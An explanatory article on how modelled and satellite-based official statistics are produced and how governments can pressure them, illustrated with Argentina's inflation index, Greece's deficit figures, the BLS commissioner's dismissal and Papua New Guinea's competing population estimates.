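# Protecting AI-produced official statistics from political pressure

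## What AI-produced official statistics are

Official statistics, such as the poverty rate, the number of inhabitants and the share of people in work, are figures that a public body publishes as the state's own measurement of a population, economy or environment. Statisticians have traditionally obtained them by counting people or asking them questions. Since about 2016, some governments have also published figures from models, which are computer programs that predict the number for a place from satellite images, phone records and similar data. These modelled estimates are predictions for people or places that nobody directly counted or surveyed. "AI" is a loose label for the models, because some are neural networks but others are regressions of a kind that statisticians used long before machine learning became popular.

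### Who produces official statistics and who depends on them

A figure is official because of the body that publishes it, whatever method produced it. In most countries the main producer is the statistical office, such as a census bureau or national statistical institute. It designs the census and household surveys, decides how to define "poor" or "unemployed", computes the results and publishes them. It rarely works alone. *The evolving role of central bank statistics* describes a "national statistical system" made up of the statistical office and other official producers, including many central banks. Professional independence means that these statisticians are free to choose their methods and decide what to release and when, without political direction. The UN Statistics Division's *SDG monitoring in the AI era* counts it among the fundamental principles of official statistics.

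The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described official statistics in a 2026 article as a public good in the economic sense, meaning that one person's use of a figure leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from using it. Markets supply such goods poorly, so the state provides them. As a result, a country usually has only one population count and one poverty rate, and users who distrust them often have no other source.

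Population counts help determine how many parliamentary seats a region has, where electoral boundaries run, and how much money a province receives when the treasury pays per person. Donors and welfare ministries direct aid to the districts with the highest poverty rates, and voters judge ministers on employment figures. Many other figures, such as income per person and vaccination coverage, are calculated by dividing by the population count, so changing the count changes them too. Lazar, Boo and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Small Area Population Estimation in the Absence of National Census*, say official endorsement of a modelled population figure is politically sensitive because of these effects on resources and political representation. Most of them work at WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton that builds such models with governments, and they have seen officials'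 hesitation firsthand.

### How a model produces an estimate

Statistical offices use models because surveys include too few people in small places to describe them reliably. *Small Area Estimation of Poverty in Four West African Countries* (Edochie, Newhouse and colleagues, 2024) started from a 2018 household survey in Mali. For the country's nine regions, the typical sampling error was about 9% of the estimated poverty rate, which is good enough to publish. For its communes, the level at which a government might decide where to send help, the error was about 42%, while countries often set their limit for publication between 15% and 30%. The survey had also reached only 244 of the 704 communes, and the last census was from 2009.

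Small area estimation methods fill this gap by combining a survey with wider data. Suppose, for example, that a country has 1,000 villages and its statistical office can afford to survey 100 of them. Interviewers visit households in those 100 villages, record what each household consumes, and calculate the share of people in each village who are below the poverty line. These 100 poverty rates are the ground truth, the direct measurements that the model will learn from.

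The office then collects covariates, the inputs the model uses to make predictions, for all 1,000 villages. Two such covariates are a village's brightness at night, scored from 0 to 5 using satellite images, and its distance from the nearest paved road. The office can obtain both for every village without sending anyone there.

In the next step, called fitting, a computer searches for the formula that uses the covariates to predict poverty rates as close as possible to those the interviewers found in the 100 surveyed villages. The result might be a poverty rate of 50%, plus one percentage point for every kilometre to the road, minus eight points for every unit of brightness.

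Finally, the office applies the formula to the other 900 villages. A village with a brightness of 1 that lies ten kilometres from the road receives an estimate of 50 + 10 − 8 = 52%. Nobody has asked its residents what they earn or eat. If half the young adults left last year to work in a mine and now send money home, the village is less poor than estimated, because neither covariate reflects the change.

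Real models follow the same steps with more inputs. Edochie and colleagues divided each country into one-kilometre squares, calculated average night-time light and other covariates for each square, and matched every surveyed household to the square at the centre of its survey zone. Their model then predicted poverty for all the squares, which they combined into communes or districts. For communes the survey had reached, the method blended the local survey result with the prediction. For the others, it used the prediction alone, and in a test in Burkina Faso those estimates agreed less closely with census-based ones. Other researchers feed whole satellite images into neural networks, which have thousands or millions of weights instead of the two in the village formula. Covariates can also come from call detail records, which are phone operators' logs of who contacted whom, when and through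 which mast, but not the content. These records indicate where people are and how densely they live.

For population, the ground truth is a head count of everyone in small sampled areas, often about three hectares each, and the model uses covariates such as building outlines to predict the population everywhere else. For employment, the ground truth comes from a labour force survey. Tax and social-security registers are often more useful covariates here than images, which carry little information about who has a job.

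All of these figures depend on the surveys used to produce them, however rich the other data. In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) raised its estimate of the 2024 extreme poverty rate in the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan from 11.8% to 14.4%, an increase of 21 million people. The main cause was one new survey dataset from Pakistan.

### Two numbers that come with an estimate

R² measures the share of the variation between places that a model reproduces. A model scores 0 if it does no better than assigning every village the national average, and 1 if it matches every village exactly. Colombia's statistical office, DANE (2024), reported an R² of 75% for a model of food insecurity in the country's municipalities that used 60 explanatory variables, so about a quarter of the variation remained unexplained. The score depends heavily on which places are included in the calculation.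 A model with many explanatory variables can fit the places it was trained on very closely and still do badly elsewhere, so statisticians prefer validation, which compares a model's estimates with ground truth not used in training.

An uncertainty interval is a range that probably contains the true value. The village above might receive an estimate of 52% with a 95% interval from 40% to 64%. The 95% figure is accurate only if the model's assumptions hold, and they may not. Lazar and colleagues report that in Zambia, the 2022 census count fell inside the 95% interval of an earlier modelled estimate in only five of ten provinces. An official who would rather announce 42% than 52% for political reasons can also say, correctly, that 42% is consistent with the data.

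### Where AI only processes the answers

Statistical offices often use AI to code survey answers or link records, rather than to predict figures for uncounted places. For example, when a respondent tells an interviewer "I look after the machines at a bottling plant", software assigns the answer to an occupation code. The United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics has a tool for this, Survey Assist, and some Latin American offices use language models for the same task. NISS's *AI Day for Federal Statistics 2026 Highlights Expanding Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes work at the US National Center for Health Statistics on linking records with machine learning.

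Mistakes in coding people's answers can shift a total, and a biased coding tool could shift it a lot. But a supervisor who doubts a code can check it against the original answer. That check isn't possible when a model estimates the figure for a village, because there are no answers to reread.

Headline figures on adoption tend to count automatic coding and full modelling together. *WP4 Survey 1 Results*, from AIML4OS, a European project on machine learning in official statistics, covers 29 institutions in 28 countries, most of them European. Of these, 26 said they used machine learning in some capacity, which includes both uses. Only 10 of the 26 had rules written specifically for machine learning, and 23 said they needed to improve at putting models into routine production.

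### How far adoption had got by 2025 and 2026

By 2026 several governments were publishing modelled or phone-based figures on crops and tourism as official statistics. A few countries that could not hold a full census had later done the same for population. Small-area poverty figures, which reflect more directly on a government's record, were mostly still labelled "experimental".

Canada's modelled crop yields are among the longest-running AI-produced official statistics. According to Statistics Canada's *Model-based principal field crop estimates, August 2025* (2025), the office has modelled preliminary yields from weather data and satellite measurements of plant health since 2016, and has used them in place of the yields from its July survey since 2020. The model estimated the 2025 wheat harvest at 36.6 million tonnes. A survey-based figure replaces the modelled one every December, and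 for 2025 it was about 9% higher, at just under 40 million tonnes, according to the Manitoba Co-operator's *Record large Canadian wheat and canola crops*. Few other AI-produced statistics are replaced by survey results so soon.

South Sudan went much further and used a model to estimate the size of its own population. It had held its last census in 2008, before independence. The *Case Study* by ESCWA, the UN commission for Western Asia, reports that civil war, famine and floods followed, with more than two million people displaced inside the country and more than two million refugees. In May and June 2021, survey teams visited 1,450 of 1,536 sample sites and counted 314,868 people, according to a presentation published by UNECA, the UN commission for Africa. A model extended the count to the rest of the country and produced an estimate of 12.4 million, about forty times the number of people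 counted.

The South Sudan National Bureau of Statistics (2023) published the results as official on 13 April 2023, almost two years after the fieldwork. A group of ministers chaired by a vice president had approved them in September 2022, and the Council of Ministers, chaired by the president, in March 2023. The information minister told Eye Radio, a Juba broadcaster, that the estimate could be lower than a real census would show, because satellites sometimes lead to mistakes. Eye Radio also reported that the head of the statistics bureau said the figure would be used for planning but not for elections, because it came from a sample and left out people displaced abroad.

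*Big Data Governance* (Rahmadian, Virantina and colleagues, 2023) reports that Indonesia's statistical office has used mobile positioning data, which show where phones are, to measure foreign visitors since 2016. The office uses the data at borders without an immigration post and combines them with immigration records. *The Use of Mobile Phone Data for Tourism and Commuting Statistics* (Lestari, 2021) also lists domestic tourism and commuting as subjects on which phone data can replace a household survey altogether. Replacing the survey saves money but removes an independent way to check the phone data.

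Colombia's statistical products differ in official standing. For the 2018 census, modellers from WorldPop (2025) helped to estimate how many people enumerators had missed in remote areas and conflict zones. DANE, the national statistics office, measures multidimensional poverty, an index of deprivations such as poor schooling or housing, every year for departments but only once a decade for municipalities. DANE (2023) set out a plan to produce a yearly municipal figure by combining survey, census and geographic data. DANE's *Predicción del IPM con imágenes satelitales* describes a version of the index predicted from satellite images. The office classes this as an experimental statistic, which it defines as one that comes from an innovative project still under development. In December 2025, it published a method note, *Estimación en áreas pequeñas de indicadores de bienestar en Colombia 2024*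 (2025), on small-area estimates of welfare for municipalities.

An experimental statistic is one that an office publishes while warning users that the method is not settled. Edochie and colleagues labelled their poverty estimates for Chad, Guinea, Mali and Niger experimental. Jofré Cañipa (2025), in *Uso de Big Data e IA en los INEs de América Latina*, reports on a consultation of statistical offices in Latin America and the Caribbean. Satellite images were in official use for environmental statistics, in experimental use for farming, and under study for social and demographic variables. He also finds a shift since 2022 from research towards official use, although plans grew fastest. In Britain, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) reports that AI in official statistics is used mainly in research, testing and administrative support, and that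 nobody has a complete view of how much producers use it.

Governments act on research maps that have no official standing. A February 2026 map co-authored by UNDP (2026) estimates the Human Development Index, a combined score for health, schooling and income, for small areas across the world. DW, the German broadcaster, illustrated the added detail with the Mexican state of Guerrero, whose 81 municipalities had until then all shared one score. WorldPop lists school planning in Sierra Leone and census planning in Benin among the uses of its population maps. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, health workers had heard that nobody lived along the Lokoro River, but in 2025 settlement maps from GRID3, a mapping programme, showed that people did. Such maps can influence where vaccines or classrooms go without passing through a statistical office or falling under the rules that bind one. Partly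 for that reason, the UN Statistics Division wants statistical offices to label which figures are observed and which are modelled wherever people use them.

### Where pressure can enter

Whatever label a modelled figure carries, people have to make a series of decisions before it appears, and someone with power over them can try to influence each one. The openings lie in five places:

- the data, where a government can cancel or underfund the survey that supplies the ground truth, or withhold phone records and other inputs;
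- the method, where an official can press for a different covariate, poverty line or version of the model after seeing what each would yield;
- the validation, where a ministry can block a test against independent measurements or publish only the flattering one;
- the release, where ministers can delay a figure, suppress it or make it wait for their approval;
- the staff, whom a government can dismiss, replace or intimidate, and who make the decisions at all the other stages.

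## Know how governments bend statistics

Most evidence on political pressure comes from conventional statistics, such as price indexes, budget deficits and job counts, because modelled estimates have a short record. Aragão and Linsi (2022), in *Many shades of wrong*, examined three well-known cases, in Argentina, Brazil and Greece. They read several hundred documents and interviewed almost a dozen people close to the events, including former finance ministers and the ousted head of Argentina's price index. They sorted the governments' actions into four types and found that, in these cases, governments rarely published a number their statisticians knew to be false.

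### The four types of manipulation

Aragão and Linsi take their definition of manipulation from Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the US Census Bureau. Prewitt defines political interference as an attempt to gain partisan or regional advantage by shaping a statistic against the judgement of a nonpartisan statistical agency. A figure can therefore be correct and still be manipulated, if it differs from the one the statisticians would have published if left alone. This matters because several figures can be correct at once. When two economists valued foreign owners' stakes in unlisted Danish companies by each method the IMF's manual accepts, the results ranged from 22% to 156% of GDP.

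In outright falsification, the crudest type, statisticians know roughly what the number is, but the government makes them publish a different one that no accepted method would produce. *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it* gives an example from the Central African Republic in the 1970s, where the country's leader reportedly ordered officials to add a million people to a census count of about two million.

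Convenient guessing happens when a statistical office has so little data that its staff must guess. A politician can then press for a more pleasing number, and the staff may not feel that they are lying. Aragão and Linsi cite the researcher Morten Jerven, who visited statistical offices in West Africa and found that governments there sometimes did not even know their population or national income.

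Governments can also bend statistics through their choice of method, though this requires better data. International standards often let statisticians choose between several methods, and officials push for whichever makes the result look best. The published figure follows the rules, so outsiders have trouble proving that the method was chosen for political reasons.

A government can also bend a statistic indirectly, by changing what goes into the calculation rather than the calculation itself. Just before the euro began, France took over the pension obligations of France Télécom in return for a one-off payment of 37.5 billion francs. The payment counted as income immediately, while the pensions would fall due years later. This helped bring the French deficit just under 3% of GDP, the limit for joining the euro, and the statisticians followed the rules throughout.

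According to Aragão and Linsi, falsification is rare because it takes an unusually strong government and causes a scandal if it comes out. Guessing suits countries with weak statistical offices, while opportunistic choice of method suits those whose offices are competent but open to pressure. Indirect means work even against a competent and independent office, because the government doesn't need the office's help. But all three of their cases involve governments that got caught, so the study would miss undetected falsification and can't show how common each type is in general.

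### Argentina's inflation index, 2007–2015

In 2007, Argentina's government had two reasons to want a low inflation figure. It faced an election, and part of its debt grew with inflation. After defaulting in 2001, it had offered creditors bonds tied to the official consumer price index, and by 2007 these made up 39% of the public debt.

Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, started with indirect methods. In May 2006 he met statisticians from INDEC, the national statistical office, and pressed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index, to tell him exactly which products and shops it covered. Aragão and Linsi presume that he wanted to pressure those shopkeepers to keep the prices of those products down. The statisticians refused to tell him, and the law supported them.

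Moreno then called the method "unpatriotic", proposed changes to it and sent his own people to follow the index's production. Bevacqua told Aragão and Linsi that the requests and threats became daily. She said they achieved little at first because staff cross-checked every entry on a secure system, and the formula was so complex that changing a few prices would not reliably produce a chosen result.

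The resistance ended in January 2007. Unexpected changes in the prices of lettuce and prepaid phone cards raised a real question about how to measure them, and the government used it to replace Bevacqua with a loyalist, Beatriz Paglieri. The new team switched to a type of health insurance whose price varied less, took hotel prices from the government's tourism secretariat instead of asking hotels, and left out foods with "abnormal" price changes. A statistician could have defended each change on technical grounds, but together they did not lower the index enough. INDEC then began excluding every price that had risen by more than 15%, and filled many of the gaps with prices the government had agreed with producers and distributors. Aragão and Linsi place this last stage close to outright falsification.

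Until 2007, the official price index for greater Buenos Aires moved closely with the indexes that provincial statisticians calculated for Rosario and Santa Fe. From then on, it lagged behind them. By 2007, private analysts put inflation at up to three times the official rate, according to *Instilling Trust through Statistics* by the IMF's chief statistician (Kroese, 2025). The error also spread to other statistics. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office pointed out in 2016 that understated inflation makes poverty look lower and economic growth look faster, because statisticians use the price index to calculate both.

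The government gained from this for a while, and by the end of 2013 it had repaid much of the index-linked debt on favourable terms. But people noticed that their own costs were rising faster than the official figure and started to use other measures. The IMF censured Argentina's data in 2013–14, and the manipulation lasted until Mauricio Macri won the presidency in 2015. By then all of INDEC's statistics had lost credibility, including those that Moreno had not interfered with.

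### Greece's deficit and the prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Aragão and Linsi argue that Greece misreported its deficit mostly through convenient guessing, although many accounts of the Greek debt crisis say that the government knew the true figure and hid it. In 2004 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, audited the Greek accounts and found that they understated the deficit in every year from 1997 to 2003. It raised the 2003 figure from 1.7% to 4.6% of GDP. The main causes of the understatement were unrecorded military spending and social security surpluses estimated without reliable surveys. Five years later, neither problem seemed to have been solved.

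Estimates of the 2009 deficit then kept rising. In December 2008 the government forecast 2% of GDP, and in mid-2009 it raised the forecast to 6%. A new government took office after the October election and announced 12.7%. The figure reached 13.6% in April 2010 and 15.4% that autumn.

Part of the increase came from the crisis itself. By some estimates, shortfalls in taxes and other revenue account for as much as half of it. Unbudgeted spending in the election year and poor forecasting also contributed. This breakdown comes from an interview with George Papaconstantinou, the finance minister who announced the higher figures, so it isn't neutral. But the auditors were also unsure of the true numbers, and Eurostat's successive estimates for the same years differ widely. Aragão and Linsi conclude that Greek officials probably knew their forecasts were too optimistic, but not by how much.

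At least one number sent to Greece's statistical office was false. According to a Eurostat report from January 2010, the finance ministry's debt department had reported an interest cost of €495 million to its superiors, who changed it to €45 million before passing it on. This lowered the reported 2008 deficit, but it explains only a small part of Greece's later revisions.

Greece put the official who corrected its deficit figures on trial. Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took charge of the country's new statistical authority, ELSTAT, in 2010. That November he sent Eurostat revised figures for 2006 to 2009 without first asking ELSTAT's board to vote on them. The European Statistics Code of Practice makes the head of a statistical office solely responsible for such decisions. Prosecutors opened an investigation in September 2011 and filed charges in 2013, according to Amstat News'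 *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case*. According to The Economist's *The hounding of Greece’s former statistics chief is disturbing*, they accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit, which allegedly cost Greece €171 billion, and of breaching his duty by not holding the vote.

*The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025) recounts that judges cleared Georgiou of the first charge for the third time in 2019. In the breach-of-duty case, which lasted longer, three judges acquitted him unanimously in December 2016, but another court retried him in 2017, convicted him and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2018, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021). He was also convicted of "simple slander", an offence that covers true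 statements if they damage someone's reputation. Amstat News (2023) reported that the Supreme Court annulled the ruling behind that conviction in May 2023.

In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial on the breach-of-duty charge. The Greek Supreme Court later agreed to reopen the case, which the International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) welcomed in August 2025. About a year later the Greek court annulled the conviction. According to *Τέλος σε έναν δικαστικό εφιάλτη* (2026), a column in the newspaper Ta Nea, the court found that the 2017 judgment had misread and misapplied the law and that Georgiou had followed the Code of Practice. The column is openly partisan, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) also reports the annulment.

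The prosecutions did not change the deficit figures, which the EU continued to support. They are more likely to affect other statisticians, who have seen that correcting a politically damaging number can lead to almost fifteen years in court.

### Brazil's "fiscal pedaling"

Brazil's government made its finances look healthier before the 2014 election by delaying repayments to state-owned banks, a practice Brazilians called *pedaladas*, or pedaling. The banks paid out unemployment benefits and Bolsa Família, a cash transfer to poor families, and the government normally reimbursed them soon afterward. From 2012 it let the unpaid bills build up. The deficit statistic counted spending only when the treasury paid, and the debt statistic left out what the treasury owed the banks for these payments. For a time, therefore, the spending appeared in neither headline figure, although the statisticians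 had calculated both correctly.

The government also asked the IMF to switch to the Brazilian central bank's method of calculating the country's debt, which gave 58.7% of GDP for 2012 instead of 68%. Aragão and Linsi consider the government's argument valid, but the IMF kept its own method for its official figures. The delayed payments never exceeded 0.8% of GDP, yet they did more political damage. The federal audit court rejected the government's 2014 accounts, which opened the way to President Dilma Rousseff's impeachment in August 2016.

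### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that the economy had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimate for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000, according to the release quoted in *July Employment Report* (Calculated Risk, 2025). Together the cuts lowered the estimates by 258,000 jobs. President Donald Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* quotes his claim that the numbers were "RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad.

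The bureau revises its job figures every month because it publishes them before all the data have arrived. It asks 121,000 employers how many people are on their payrolls, and many answer late. The bureau bases its first estimate on the answers it has, then recalculates it in each of the next two months as more come in. It also updates the seasonal adjustment, which removes the effects of regular events such as school holidays. Once a year it checks the survey against unemployment insurance records, which give a much fuller count.

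A small error in the total number of jobs can cause a large error in the monthly change. Axios' *Trump firing of BLS head imperils trust in economic data* gives the June total as 159.724 million jobs at first and 159.466 million after revision. The revision lowered the total by less than 0.2% but cut the reported growth for the month by about 90%.

McEntarfer had almost no opportunity to alter these figures. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in 2019, told PBS that a commissioner has no access to data collection or the calculation of results. Beach said commissioners first see the figures on the Wednesday before a Friday release, when staff have already loaded them for publication. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives the day as Tuesday and reports that about 40 people take part in the final preparations. Experts told the Star Tribune that even a commissioner with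 bad intentions could not meddle in the short run, or without someone noticing. Over several years a commissioner has more influence, because they can affect the agency's methods, staff and priorities.

The administration made two arguments for the dismissal. One was that the bureau had become unreliable. The White House's *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025) lists large revisions, technical errors and cases in which financial firms received data before the public. Evidence supports much of this. Bloomberg's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025) describes the revisions of 1 August as the steepest since the pandemic and attributes them partly to seasonal adjustment and a wider trend of low response rates. In September 2025 the annual check suggested that the survey had overstated employment in March by 911,000 jobs. A new commissioner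 would face the same problem, because its main cause, according to Horrigan's *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*, is that the survey cannot capture new businesses or immediately detect when others close.

Trump also argued that McEntarfer had falsified the figures, but nobody has produced evidence for this. Stephen Miran, a senior White House economist, called for "fresh eyes" at the bureau but did not repeat the claim, and said he had no competing survey. Trump also said that the bureau had inflated job growth to help the Democrats in 2024 and had corrected it only after the election. But the bureau announced on 21 August 2024, more than two months before the vote, that it was cutting its estimate by 818,000 jobs, as a fact check by Good Morning America points out. Two weeks before the 2025 revisions, Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that large downward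 revisions were likely. Other employment data already suggested this.

The dismissal did not change a number, so it does not fit any of Aragão and Linsi's four types. It put pressure on the staff, who might then be less willing to resist manipulation. The American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025) compares McEntarfer's case with an earlier American one. In 2005 Larry Greenfeld, who headed the Bureau of Justice Statistics, refused to remove findings about police treatment of black and Hispanic drivers from a news release. The Justice Department never issued the release, and Greenfeld lost the post.

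Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had joined the bureau as an economist in 2015. The vote was 51 to 47 and covered dozens of other nominees (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Matsumoto had promised senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau would announce it beforehand with the supporting research.

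Hours before the vote, the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. It had also reported job losses in several months of 2025 and 2026. These releases suggest that its staff were still publishing unwelcome figures a year after she was dismissed, though with fewer resources. By one estimate, more than a third of the senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. A 43-day government shutdown had also left the country without an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in the bureau's history.

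### When manipulation is likeliest

Other researchers have searched large sets of official figures for signs of manipulation, for example by comparing reported growth with electricity use or night-time light. Aragão and Linsi reviewed these studies and found three recurring triggers for manipulation.

- Outside bodies set hard targets. Several studies found that the EU's limits on deficits gave governments a stronger motive to misreport them. Another found that the national income figures of developing countries tend to fall on the convenient side of the World Bank's thresholds for aid.
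- Elections are near. The signs are strongest before unscheduled elections, when a government has no time to improve the economy by spending more.
- Public finances or economic growth are in trouble. The signs of manipulation increase with debt and during recessions.

Most of the distortions were modest. The triggers also tend to coincide, as in Greece in 2009, when the government faced the EU's deficit limit, an election and a financial crisis. A poverty estimate can also become a hard target if a district must be above a certain rate to qualify for aid.

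### The four types in a modelled estimate

Each type of manipulation has an equivalent when a model produces the figure:

- Outright falsification would mean overwriting the model's result for a province before publication.
- Convenient guessing would mean announcing the most flattering value in a wide uncertainty interval for places that no interviewer has visited.
- Opportunistic choice of method would mean running several defensible models and publishing the one with the lowest poverty rate.
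- Indirect means would include installing street lights in poor villages so that they look richer in satellite images.

Convenient guessing and opportunistic choice of method matter most where ground truth is scarce. If a recent survey covers every district well, anyone can compare a flattering estimate with the survey results. In Mali, the household survey missed about two thirds of the communes. Two models could fit the surveyed communes equally well and still disagree about the rest, so an official could choose the lower estimates without contradicting any survey result. The analysts might even believe they had chosen the better model.

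Making such a choice also takes fewer accomplices than Moreno needed. He had to replace the head of the price index, and her successor's team then had to change one group of prices after another. With a model, a single analyst can alter the estimates for every village at once by changing one setting.

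## Find the choices that can move a modelled estimate

Papua New Guinea had four different population figures between 2022 and 2025, and the highest was almost twice the lowest. Two came from models. The second model's code and a description of its method are public, so outsiders can follow each step and see where another reasonable choice would have changed the total.

### Four figures for Papua New Guinea

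| Made public | Population | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2022 | 9.4 million | The government's official estimate |
| December 2022 | About 17 million | Leaked UN study based on satellite images and surveys |
| July 2023 | 11,781,559 (for 2021) | Model released by the statistical office and the UN |
| November 2025 | 10,185,363 (for 2024) | Census |

The country had no reliable recent count to start from. The 2000 census found 5.19 million people. The 2011 census found 7.28 million, but the cabinet later told the statistical office to explain why that census had failed. The pandemic then delayed the census due in 2020.

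Without a new count, demographers had to start from an old one and assume a growth rate. Bourke and Allen (2021), in *Estimating the population of Papua New Guinea in 2020*, started from the 2000 census and tried three annual rates that earlier censuses had reported. They got a 2020 population of 8.5 million at 2.5% growth, 8.8 million at 2.7%, and 9.6 million at 3.1%. The choice of growth rate alone moved the estimate by more than a million people.

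In December 2022 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked study by UNFPA, the UN's population agency, that put Papua New Guinea's population at about 17 million. According to The National's *Leaked report of PNG population an assumption, says Marape*, Prime Minister James Marape called this "an assumption" and said the statistical office's estimates were between 9 and 11 million. Without defending the number, UNFPA's representative in the country said the study had leaked before the government could review it and that she expected publication the following year. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote that a government "gag order" made it difficult for outsiders to judge the method.

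The leaked figure mattered partly because it would have lowered income per head, from 7,110 kina a year to 3,896 according to The National. The country would have looked much poorer in international comparisons, even though nobody's income had changed. The Lowy Institute expected the country to drop from the lower-middle-income group to the low-income group. Its ratios of doctors and police officers to residents would also have fallen.

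There were also good reasons to doubt the figure. The Lowy Institute calculated that the population would have had to grow by 5.5% a year since 2000 to reach 17 million, compared with the 3.1% a year reported between the 2000 and 2011 censuses. International IDEA's *Population mystery raises governance questions* (2022) reports that experts quoted in the press were unconvinced by the number but agreed that the country needed a new census.

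In July 2023 the statistical office and UNFPA released the estimate of 11.78 million. It probably came from the same project as the leaked figure, since the funder, the UN agency and the types of data match. No source establishes why the estimate fell by more than five million. The modellers may have corrected a technical error, the government may have pressed for a lower number, or both may have happened. The published figure was still above the range that Marape had named, which is weak evidence that the government did not dictate it. Because the first study stayed unpublished, outsiders could not compare the two models to find out why the estimate fell.

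UNFPA's *10 million Population confirmed for Papua New Guinea* (2025) gives the census total as 10,185,363. That makes 17 million very unlikely, because the enumerators would have had to miss at least two people in every five. If the population grew by about 3% a year, the census implies roughly 9.3 million people in 2021, and the released model's estimate is about a quarter higher. The census may have missed people, as earlier ones did, so it is unclear how much of the gap is the model's error.

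### The counts the model learned from

WorldPop, a research group in Southampton, produced the released estimate with the national statistical office. They used bottom-up population modelling, which starts from head counts in some places and predicts the rest. WorldPop's *Modelled Population Estimates for Papua New Guinea, version 1.0* (2023) reports that the country has 32,100 census units, the small areas that enumerators work through one at a time. The modellers had recent counts for 16,903 of them and predicted the populations of the other 15,197.

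Most of the counts came from Rotarians Against Malaria, a charity that hands out mosquito nets. Its teams count the people in each household beforehand to work out how many nets to bring, so households might gain by reporting extra members. Tatem, Boo and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in small area population estimation*, warn that counts from such campaigns can include inflated or duplicated households and can also leave households out. The teams also do not visit a random sample of villages, and some of the places they miss are the most remote. If a separate survey showed that the household sizes were too high, a modeller could reasonably reduce them and get a lower national total.

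The net campaign had data for 17,788 units, but WorldPop could match only 15,468 of them to the official boundary map, so the other 2,320 dropped out. Someone with local knowledge might have placed many of them by hand, which would change the total if those villages were unusually large or small for their surroundings.

A further 1,959 units came from a listing of buildings and residents in towns, which the statistical office made in 2021 to prepare for the census. Both sources had counts for 524 units, and these counts differed. Neither source was consistently higher, so WorldPop took the average. It could instead have used the newer count or the one from the statistical office's own staff. These units make up 3% of those with data, so the choice would probably have little effect on the national estimate but could change the estimate for a particular town.

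The modellers also had to decide whether to allow for systematic differences between the two sources. In *Estimating small area population from health intervention campaign surveys*, Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues (2025) tested a term for this in a simpler version of the model. They dropped it because the model scored slightly better without it on a standard measure that rewards close fit and penalises complexity. They also left it out of the final model to keep the two versions comparable. If net campaigns overcount, a model without this term cannot directly adjust for the difference.

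### The map of buildings

Apart from head counts, the most important input is a map of buildings. WorldPop used an experimental, non-public product from the satellite company Planet. Planet's neural network gives each square of about five metres a score for how likely it is to contain a building or road. The modellers added up the scores within larger squares of about 100 metres and called the result "building intensity". The "people per building" in their model is therefore people per unit of building intensity.

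Another company's map would give different scores. Tatem and colleagues report substantial differences between building datasets and expect these to cause significant differences in population estimates. An outsider can download WorldPop's code but needs Planet's permission to rerun it on the same map, so a critic who suspects the map has distorted the total cannot easily check.

The map is known to miss buildings under permanent tree cover, because satellites can't see them. Nnanatu and colleagues compared the map with the head counts and found forested areas where the teams had counted far more people than the mapped buildings could explain. Two other satellite-based maps had the same problem or a worse one.

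Failing to detect buildings can make the population estimate too high. Suppose 150 people live in a forest village with 30 houses, but the satellite detects only three of the houses. The village then appears to have 50 people per house. A model trained on this village will predict crowded houses in similar places, including those where the satellite detects every house.

### The two-step formula

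To reduce this error, Nnanatu and colleagues first predicted how much building there should be in each census unit, and then used the prediction in place of the raw satellite score. Their final formula for the population of a unit is:

**people = predicted people per building × predicted buildings**

For the first step, they fitted a formula to the satellite scores using 13 covariates, such as slope, rainfall and distance to roads. The formula also takes account of the unit's province, its type of settlement and its neighbours, so a village with few visible buildings receives a higher value if similar villages nearby have many. The second step begins by dividing each head count by the predicted buildings to get a density. The modellers then fitted a second formula to these densities, with 15 covariates, and used it to predict the density of the units without a count. In simplified form, both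 formulas look like this:

**predicted value = exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + settlement effect + location effect)**

The x's are the covariates, the b's are the weights the computer finds, and exp is the exponential function, which keeps every prediction above zero. The settlement effect raises or lowers the prediction for units of a given type, and the location effect does the same for units in a given area.

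The choice between one step and two changes the result. In most provinces, the one-step version, which assumes the satellite scores are accurate, produced higher population estimates than the two-step version. Nnanatu and colleagues had good reasons to prefer two steps. They created an artificial population with a known total, deleted some of its buildings and head counts at random, and checked how well each version recovered the total. The two-step version reduced the relative error by 32% to 73% in these tests, and by about 32% with the real data.

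However, trees do not hide buildings at random. The first step is also trained on the incomplete map, so if trees cover most of the buildings in a region, its prediction there will probably still be too low. The article does not mention the leaked figure of 17 million. Errors caused by tree cover in a one-step model are only a possible explanation for the fall from a very high estimate to a lower one.

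The team also had to choose the covariates, starting from 52 candidates. It used stepwise regression, which adds or removes one covariate at a time and keeps the change if the fit improves. A different stopping rule could select different covariates and so change the predictions for the uncounted units.

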